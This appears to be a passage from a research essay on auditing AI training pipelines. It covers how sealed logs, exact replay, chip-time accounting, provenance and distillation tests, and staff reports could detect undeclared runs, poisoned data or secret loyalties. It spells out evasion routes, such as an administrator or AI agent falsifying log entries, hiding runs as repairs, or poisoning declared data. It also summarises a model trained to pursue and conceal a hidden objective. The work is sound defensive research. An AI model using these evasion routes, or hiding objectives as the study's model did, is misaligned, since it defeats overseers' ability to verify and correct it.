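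The formula assumes that auditors choose each run independently. They might prefer to open whole tuning searches, because 75 runs that differ only in their settings take little longer to examine than one. But if all ten tampered runs belonged to the same search, opening 5% of searches would give only a 5% chance of finding any of them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested similar arithmetic within single runs. They simulated cheaters who skipped the last 10% of training and faked the records, and a verifier replayed ten randomly chosen segments. The formula predicts that at most 35% of these runs would escape detection, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model. They calculate that someone who tampered with only one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught.

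Their work also shows why the verifier should choose segments using a random number generated only after the researcher has committed to the records, so that the researcher can't predict the choice. If the verifier has a fixed number of checks and reveals them gradually, a researcher who has seen the last one knows that the rest of the run won't be checked and can fake it. For the sealed log, auditors can avoid both problems by waiting for the hourly fingerprint and then deciding whether to check each entry separately, with the same probability for each.

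Auditors are more likely to find a tampered run if they open a larger share of the runs that somebody used. Suppose people copied or read files from 4,000 of the 100,000 runs. If auditors can open 5,000 runs, they could choose 2,000 of those 4,000 and 3,000 of the other 96,000. They would then have a 50% chance of opening a tampered run in the smaller group, instead of 5%. Opening the other 3,000 gives them some chance of catching an attacker who passes on results in a way that the machines don't record.

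Random opening is a poor defence against a careful insider who needs only one run. The scheme depends mainly on the gate, so it would be a mistake for a laboratory to save effort by dropping the gate and keeping only random opening.

### Storage, delay and secrecy

A log of 100,000 runs, at 10 kilobytes per entry, takes up only one gigabyte. But a fingerprint in the log is useful only while the file it identifies still exists. If every run produced a billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, the final weights would fill 200 terabytes, as much as 100 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. Keeping 20 intermediate checkpoints per run, so that auditors could replay parts of the training, would take another 4 petabytes. An exact replay also needs the state of the training software, which would take up more space.

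Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by committing to fingerprints during the run and deleting most of the checkpoints once the verifier has drawn its segments. This took 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping everything. A developer could do the same across runs. If auditors decided soon after each run ended whether to include it in their 5% sample, the developer could delete the intermediate checkpoints of the other 95%, and storage would fall from 4 petabytes to 200 terabytes.

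Deletion causes a problem if a team later wants to promote an output from a run outside the sample, because auditors could check the run's data, code and final weights but could not replay its training. For a small ablation, the easiest solution is to repeat the run with full records, which costs a few hundred dollars, and promote the new output. For an expensive run, the developer should keep the checkpoints from the outset.

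Auditors can afford to replay runs if they do it selectively. Checking a run in SciCheck takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training it again, mostly because the verifier trains its own model for comparison. For 5,000 ablations at $450 each, checking would cost $3.4 million to $5.2 million. This is small compared with research budgets of billions of dollars, and replaying only a few segments of each run would cost much less. The ratio might differ for models larger than the tiny ones tested.

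Delay is a more serious objection for the largest runs. Spoczynski and colleagues measured a training overhead of under 8%, mostly from generating the records. On a 90-day pretraining run, 8% would be about a week, and a laboratory might reasonably refuse to lose a week of its most expensive computing. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that research teams could concentrate their checks at publication or deployment. That would fit the promotion gate well, as long as the scheduler still makes a basic entry for every experiment, because nobody can make an honest record of the starting files afterwards.

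The gate will also cause delays when it stops harmless files. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often this happens and how often people can tell from the quarantine record what to fix. Those results will matter because researchers who regularly lose an afternoon to false alarms will press for exceptions, which an attacker could also use.

Sealing protects most of a developer's secrets, but someone who read 5,000 randomly chosen experiments would have a good idea of what the developer was working on. Auditors could read the entries on the developer's premises and take away only their findings. The developer might also ask to delay random openings by several months, by which time the ideas would be worth less to a competitor. That delay seems reasonable for experiments nobody has promoted, but the history of a promoted run should be opened immediately, before the model reaches customers.

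### When an insider administers the log

An ordinary researcher can't easily falsify a record that the scheduler makes automatically, but the person who runs the scheduler can. Sealing stops that person from changing an old entry unnoticed, but not from entering false information or turning off the recording software for one job. An AI agent with administrator credentials could do the same.

The Atlas prototype doesn't solve this, because Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the log's operator is trustworthy. They expect model vendors and independent parties to run such logs. For secret loyalties, a log run entirely by the vendor is the weaker choice, since the vendor's staff are among the suspects.

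The laboratory can make tampering harder by dividing the work. People who administer the scheduler should not also train models or hold the log's signing keys, and two people should have to approve any change to the recording software. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve changes to datasets, and using write-once storage, which physically prevents anyone from overwriting a record. Auditors should hold a fingerprint of the approved recording software, so that they can use trusted hardware to check whether the scheduler is running that version.

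Since a chief executive may be able to bypass these controls, an outside organisation should operate the log. An executive who wanted to remove an entry would then need that organisation's help. The developer could encrypt each entry before sending it and keep the key, so that the operator would know the number of entries and the order in which they arrived, but not their contents. The source of the operator's funding also matters. For high-assurance audits, Brundage and colleagues want the money to come from somewhere other than the company under audit.

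The encryption key needs a safeguard too, because a developer could claim to have lost it when auditors asked to open an awkward entry. The developer could give half the key to the auditors and half to a third party, so that the two could open an entry together but neither could alone. If an entry still can't be opened, the gate should refuse everything that came from the run it records.

The chips could also keep records themselves, which would reduce reliance on the scheduler. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that built-in software on each chip copy the model weights in its memory at random moments and save a fingerprint of them. The developer would keep a record of each training run that could explain those fingerprints, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. A scheduler administrator could not turn off this software, and physical inspection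 would probably reveal tampering with a chip.

Shavit's method works best for very large runs. If an owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 60 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁶ FLOP within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, they would need about 24,300. GPT-3 used 130,000 times as much compute as the ablation A17. Shavit also wants to exempt some chips for education and small-scale research, where compliance would be too burdensome, and an ablation like A17 could run on those chips.

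Chip records could therefore confirm the scheduler's entries for a pretraining run, but they offer little protection against an administrator who falsifies the entry for a small experiment. Only AAL-4, the highest of Brundage and colleagues' four audit levels, is meant to detect both selective disclosure and small runs that are never logged.

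## Checking that nothing was left out

An administrator who can falsify the log can hide a run from any auditor who relies on it. Auditors therefore need evidence from outside the log. They can repeat parts of the training, compare the recorded runs with the time the chips spent working, test whether two models are related, look directly for a hidden goal, and listen to staff.

### Replaying training steps

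In 2021, *Proof-of-Learning* proposed replaying recorded training steps and accepting any result close enough to the recorded checkpoint. To save effort, it focused mainly on the steps that had changed the weights most.

Both shortcuts helped attackers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later researchers found ways to forge logs that passed the check with fewer resources than honest training requires. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds that a margin of error lets an attacker shift the weights slightly at each step, and these shifts accumulate. An insider who knows that auditors look at the largest changes can keep the harmful ones small.

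Nguyen and colleagues also tried a check that needs less computation, using statistics that the training software records at every step, such as the size of each update. It caught strong tampering that affected every step. But a forged run that reused genuine statistics looked no more unusual than an honest run under any statistical method they tried, and only recomputation exposed it.

The margin of error was there because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different models of chip split it differently. Most training software has a deterministic mode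 that gives the same result every time on one machine, but another type of chip may still give a different result.

### An exactly repeatable pretraining run

In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model whose training anyone can repeat exactly, even on a different type of chip. Their company, Gensyn, wrote RepOps, a software library that adds numbers in the same order on all hardware. It also standardizes other details that vary between chips, such as whether to round between a multiplication and the addition that follows, and whether to treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random numbers depend only on a starting seed and a position in a sequence. The data arrives in the same order regardless of how many chips are used.

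Gensyn trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 chips. Training took 80,957 steps over about 30 days. The company published the dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step. An auditor can replay a step on a consumer graphics card or an Apple computer and should get exactly the same bits.

At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on eight chips, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for an ordinary step and about 2.4 years for the full run. They therefore want many independent auditors to check a few steps each, but they don't report how many steps outsiders have checked. Gensyn itself had to restart training several times after engineering problems, and used the fingerprints to compare the repeated steps with the originals.

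Making training exactly repeatable made it about 5 times slower than with ordinary software on all 48 chips, and nearly 7 times slower on eight. The slowdown was smaller on 48 chips partly because the cluster's slow network slowed the ordinary software more, so a laboratory with a faster network might not see the same improvement. At the prices and speeds used earlier, pretraining a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $100 million. A fivefold slowdown would add $400 million, which few companies would pay for an audit.

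RepOps is also proprietary, so auditors must either examine it or trust the company that wrote it. Still, the project was the first to demonstrate that a complete pretraining run can be replayed exactly across different machines.

### Replay on matching hardware

Xia and colleagues' system costs less because the auditor uses the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. They designed it for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to know that the company did the work as agreed. The company records every step, saves a full checkpoint every few steps and seals the records. The auditor chooses which steps to replay only after that.

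In the main test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three violations: a false report of the model's error, a false report of how much the weights had changed, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, but the eighth was a planted violation. The record gave the change in the weights as zero, while the replay gave about 0.085. The auditor stopped there, after about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate, targeted checks caught the other two violations.

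Replays in other runs matched exactly for all 2,100 steps tested, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Recording and deterministic calculation together slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter models by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the training texts. That is much easier to accept than a fivefold slowdown. However, these runs trained only small adapters, and a frontier pretraining run might behave differently.

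Xia and colleagues also tried ranking steps by how unusual their reported error and weight changes looked, then taking most of the sample from the top 15%. In 200-step runs, that group contained 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In a separate cost comparison, ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two sets of learning-rate violations but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. They chose the sample sizes for these comparisons using knowledge of where the violations were, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

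When checking for secret loyalties, auditors should probably choose training steps uniformly at random. A step that trains on a few well-written poisoned conversations may look ordinary, and an insider could deliberately make it look that way.

### Undeclared data and poisoned data

A training step can be written as

Sᵢ = T(Sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

where Sᵢ₋₁ is the complete state before the step, including the weights, the position in the random sequence and the running averages that the training software keeps. The batch of data is xᵢ, and T is the training code with its settings. If an auditor computes Sᵢ from the declared inputs and every bit matches, almost certainly nothing else affected the step. An extra document, a different learning rate or a direct edit to the weights would have changed the result.

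The match doesn't show that the declared inputs were harmless. If a batch contains a poisoned document, so does the auditor's copy, and the replay produces the same poisoned weights.

Suppose an insider adds 250 undeclared poisoned documents to a run like Open-1B's, each in a different step. If auditors replay 1% of the steps at random, they have about a 92% chance of replaying at least one affected step and finding a mismatch. If all 250 documents are in one step, the chance is only 1%. But if the documents are in the declared dataset, replaying every step will produce no mismatch, and auditors would have to find them by examining a dataset of 332 million documents.

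An auditor can be certain which documents went into training, but Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that the auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Xia and colleagues are more careful and explicitly exclude harmful data that the company declared.

Replay also doesn't check what happened before its starting checkpoint. To rule out an undeclared input to the whole model, auditors would need matching replays of every step back to random weights, or to a checkpoint that others had already checked this way. If they replay only a sample of steps, they can only say how likely they were to find a given amount of tampering.

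The same approach could cover data preparation. In the worked example, auditors could run the classifier from ablation A17 on a sample of the raw web pages and confirm that it keeps the pages in the declared dataset. They could also regenerate some of teacher T2's answers, if the laboratory had saved the instructions and random seeds. Neither project tested this, and neither replayed reinforcement learning, which would require reproducing the model's attempts and their scores as well as the weight updates.

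### Accounting for chip time

Replay can check only the runs that auditors know about. But an undeclared run also takes up chips, so auditors can look for time that the company can't explain:

unexplained time = chips × hours − logged runs − customer use − idle time and repairs

A laboratory with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. The table compares this total with the sizes of four kinds of undeclared work. Calculated sizes assume H100 chips running at half their peak speed.

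| Undeclared work | Chip-hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 57 million | 26% |
| Continued pretraining of a trillion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 6.8 million | 3% |
| A fine-tune that takes 10,000 chip-hours | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on 10,000 conversations | About 33 | 0.00002% |

Auditors would be very unlikely to miss the largest run, and would probably notice the continued pretraining. But if the accounts are accurate to within 1%, the unexplained chip time could include 216 fine-tunes of 10,000 chip-hours each, or about 65,000 of the smallest.

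An accuracy of 1% may also be optimistic. Gensyn's chips were assigned to Open-1B for 29.5 days and spent 27.8 of them training. The company lost the other 6% to failures and other engineering problems. The same share at the larger laboratory would be about 12 million chip-hours, and an insider could try to hide a run by reporting it as repairs.

Auditors can do better by examining each machine separately. Suppose the 10,000-chip-hour fine-tune uses 500 chips for 20 hours. At the roughly 485 watts per chip that Donaghy and colleagues measured, it draws about 240 kilowatts. That is only 0.5% of the power used by 100,000 such chips, so it would be hard to notice on the laboratory's main meter. But meters on those 500 chips' machines would show high power use while the log listed the machines as idle. This wouldn't help if the insider ran the fine-tune under the name of a logged experiment,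 because the log would then account for the machines' time. Auditors would have to replay that experiment to find the deception.

The Joint Research Centre study has a chapter on undeclared runs, though it concerns companies that evade the AI Act's compute threshold. Erben and colleagues propose treating a more than tenfold mismatch between a company's two compute estimates as evidence of a violation, and adding a third estimate based on energy use. These checks would expose only crude underreporting, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a company could fake the figures behind all the estimates.

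Cloud providers could supply more independent figures, since they already record customers' usage for billing. Erben and colleagues note that these records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and that a customer could split the work among several providers. The records are also less independent if the AI developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. Regulators could look for undeclared clusters by requiring chip sellers to report large purchases, or by using satellite images and energy data.

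The chip fingerprints that Shavit proposed in 2023 would show which run a chip was working on, not just that it was busy. Erben and colleagues expect that such a system would be highly effective if everyone adopted it, but they wrote in 2025 that the technology was not yet available. The system would also need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers.

These checks don't cover work done elsewhere. At $2 an hour, 10,000 chip-hours on rented machines cost $20,000, and training a small classifier costs a few dollars. The laboratory's own accounts would still balance, so auditors would have to look for signs of the outside work in the model itself.

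### Testing whether two models are related

Several statistical tests estimate whether one model descends from another. Auditors could use them to compare a released model with every checkpoint a company has kept, including those it says it didn't use.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights and calculates how likely they would be to look this similar if training had started from separate random weights. The internal units of a newly created network have no natural order, so shuffling them gives an equally plausible network. If two models are unrelated, their units should match no better in their real order than in a shuffled one, and the chance of the real order beating 99 shuffled ones is 1 in 100. The test identified every related pair among the 210 pairs of 21 public models, and it remained effective after long fine-tuning. A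 second test, which compares the models' internal activity, can still work when a model's architecture has been changed or its origin deliberately disguised, but it gives less exact probabilities.

Other tests need only a model's answers. A 2025 test by Nikolic and colleagues measures how often two models choose the same next word and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated models. In *Witness Overlap*, the test identified 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly linked 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

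The same test did much worse in Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), *Stemma*, where the models being compared often used different prompt formats. With false alarms allowed on 1% of unrelated pairs, it found only 19% of the related pairs, while the paper's own test found 88%. The paper's test uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives the same wrong answer, one that an unrelated model seldom gives. In one example, a descendant gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10.

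A false-alarm rate of 1% is still high for a large laboratory, because auditors who compare a released model with 2,000 unrelated checkpoints can expect about 20 false alarms. The test is therefore better for deciding which records to examine than for accusing anyone of leaving out an ancestor. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning, and they assume that nobody has altered the model to evade the test.

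A merged model can have several ancestors, and a test that identifies only the most likely one will miss the others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely ancestors. When two of 50 candidates were real ancestors, the set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a model's training data to test whether another model descends from it. Later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, so a descendant's behaviour should correlate with that order. The test can also check whether a descendant generated a piece of text. An auditor with a complete training log might therefore be able to check which model produced a batch of synthetic data.

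### Detecting an undeclared teacher

Tests for shared weights can miss a teacher model, so detecting distillation reliably takes a different method. Zhang and colleagues included distilled models but don't give a separate success rate for them.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

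score = L(earlier) − L(student)

where L is how surprising each model finds the teacher's answers, averaged over the words. If a candidate's answers score 1.2 with the earlier checkpoint and 0.8 with the student, its score is 0.4. If another candidate's answers go from 1.3 to 1.2, its score is only 0.1, so the first candidate is the more likely teacher.

The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students in the main experiment. When it used only the student's surprisal, without the earlier checkpoint, it never identified the right teacher for students of two of the three teachers tested. The experiments covered only students trained to imitate a single teacher's written answers in the last stage of training.

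Further training of a distilled model doesn't necessarily hide its teacher. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, compare patterns of grammar, such as how often an adjective, a noun and a verb appear in sequence. They tested 12 public models that other groups had built from students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly through reinforcement learning. Their method traced all 12 to R1, whether the questions were mathematical or conversational, and correctly found no sign of R1 in the two original base models.

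Rawat and colleagues' method also identified all 12 from mathematical questions when it had the right earlier checkpoint. It found none on one set of conversational questions and four on another. With a checkpoint from after the distillation, it found only three, even on mathematical questions. Auditors inside a company should have the right checkpoint if the company has kept its log honestly, so they could use both methods.

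| Test | Result | Does it detect distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Found all related pairs among 210 | No, if the student began from separate random weights |
| Nikolic and colleagues' test, in *Witness Overlap* | Found 91% of related pairs, with 0.04% false alarms | Not shown |
| Zhang and colleagues | Found 88% of related pairs, with 1% false alarms | Unclear |
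| Rawat and colleagues | Named the teacher of all 19 students | Yes, if the teacher is a candidate |
| Jang and colleagues | Named the teacher of all 12 later models | Yes, if the teacher is a candidate |

Requiring a list of candidates is a serious limitation because auditors may not know that an undeclared teacher exists. Jang and colleagues' method can return no match, but they stress that this doesn't prove that none of the candidates was the teacher. They also warn that the outputs of successive versions of one model may be too similar to tell apart. This would often be a problem inside a laboratory, where the likely teachers are versions of the same model.

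These experiments also used students that learned a great deal from their teachers. A few hundred answers from a hidden model, mixed into a much larger dataset, might teach the student a narrow behaviour without noticeably changing its grammar. Distillation tests are therefore a good check for an undeclared major teacher but a weak one for a small poisoned batch.

### Looking for the hidden goal

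Auditors could also investigate the finished model's objectives without consulting the records at first. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. One group at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about the objective tried to identify it.

The model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want this. To instill this objective, the researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a fondness for recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective rather than only 47 specific behaviors. The researchers also trained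 it to keep this objective secret.

| Team | Access | Time until the main discovery | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 hours | 31 hours |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but used only the data and conversations with the model | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | Conversations with the model through an API | No discovery in over 14 hours | Over 70 hours |

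All three successful teams found the cause by locating the made-up documents, which formed only 0.01% of a collection of 4.5 million texts. The first two used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The third got the model to mention reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team useful search terms for the data. The fourth team never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the model's related behaviours.

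The experiment is fairly strong evidence that training data helps auditors, since the third team succeeded without examining the weights. It is weaker evidence about how often an audit would succeed, because there were only four teams, they differed in size and background, and the team without data came from outside Anthropic. A careful attacker would also not leave documents explaining the plan, whereas this training data spelled out the knowledge behind the objective, which Marks and colleagues note may have made the task unrealistically easy.

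The most important limitation for a declaration is that the data given to the teams included the incriminating documents. If a company had left those documents out, the first three teams would have lost the evidence they used to solve the case. They might still have noticed the gap, because a model that repeatedly describes a study missing from its declared training data may have learned about it from something undeclared. Models also invent studies, so failing to find the study in the declared data wouldn't prove that anything was left out, but it would be a good reason to replay the training steps or ask more questions.

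A secret loyalty that appears only in narrow circumstances would be harder to find than an objective that affects many ordinary answers. Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could test every plausible combination of a beneficiary and a triggering condition. With 100 of each, and 20 automated conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. They consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad list. If someone could tell the auditors who the beneficiary was, they would need only 2,000 conversations.

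### Reports from staff

Employees are the people most likely to know what was left out. They may know about a run on rented machines, an instruction to delete a record, or the real reason for choosing one dataset over another. The technical checks cannot recover a conversation in which an executive asked for a change.

Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for anonymous reports, with confidentiality and protection from retaliation for people who give their names. The AI Act already applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations, though Erben and colleagues leave open whether the authorities need to add anything for the Act's own duties. The directive probably leaves a gap for declarations, because it protects people who report breaches of EU rules, and leaving a run out of a voluntary declaration might not be one. The contract between the developer and its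 auditors should therefore give the same protection to anyone who reports an omission.

Staff can report an omission only if they know what the company declared. Each team should be able to read the entries for its own work, and the person responsible for each run should confirm its entries directly to the auditors. In the worked example, the engineers who built S2's training data would quickly notice if teacher T2 was missing, without seeing the rest of the declaration.

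Reporting works best against plans that involve several people. If five people know about an omission and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. An executive would choose people who were unlikely to talk, so the real figure could be much lower. If one engineer acts alone, or an AI agent does the tampering, there may be nobody to report it.

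### Which side channels the checks cover

The checks are most useful together because each relies on different evidence. The table matches them to the ways something undeclared could affect a model. It leaves out swapping the model after release, which requires checks on the model being served.

| Side channel | Most useful checks | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Extra data, code or settings in a declared run | Exact replay | Changes in steps that nobody replayed |
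| Weights from an undeclared model | Repeating the merge, replay, tests of descent | A disguised or outside parent whose record looks ordinary |
| A large undeclared run | Chip-time accounts | Work on chips unknown to the auditors |
| A small undeclared run | Machine-by-machine accounts, staff reports | Work done elsewhere or under another run's name |
| An undeclared teacher | Distillation tests, repeating its answers | A teacher not among the candidates, or one that wrote very little |
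| An undeclared filter | Repeating the selection | A selection made before the records begin |
| Biased grades | Repeating the scoring, testing the reward model | A bias that appears only in rare cases |
| A person's undisclosed choice | Staff reports | Someone acting alone |

Exact replay deserves priority for post-training runs, because they are short enough to replay in full and are where an insider can have the most effect with the least data. Replaying every step of a fine-tuning run covers tampering confined to one step as well as tampering spread over many. For pretraining, it is more realistic to replay a random sample of steps and use chip-time accounts to find large runs that are missing altogether.

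Two gaps remain even if a company uses all these checks. The first is poisoned data that the company declares and that looks harmless. Replaying the training will match the declared results, the declared runs will account for the chip time, and a test for related models will find nothing. Auditors can only trace where the data came from, read it and test the model, and all three might miss a well-designed loyalty that the data trained into the model.

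Data made outside the company with a false account of its origin can also escape these checks. If an undeclared model wrote some answers on rented machines and the records credit those answers to human contractors, the declaration will include the answers but not the model. The laboratory's log and chip accounts will show nothing wrong, and the sample may be too small for a distillation test.

A developer can narrow both gaps by replacing answers of doubtful origin, as Google DeepMind did in its distillation experiments. It could keep the questions from an outside dataset and have a model that auditors have already attested write new answers. This removes whatever the original answers carried, but not any bias in the choice of questions, and it can't be done for the trillions of words of web text used in pretraining.
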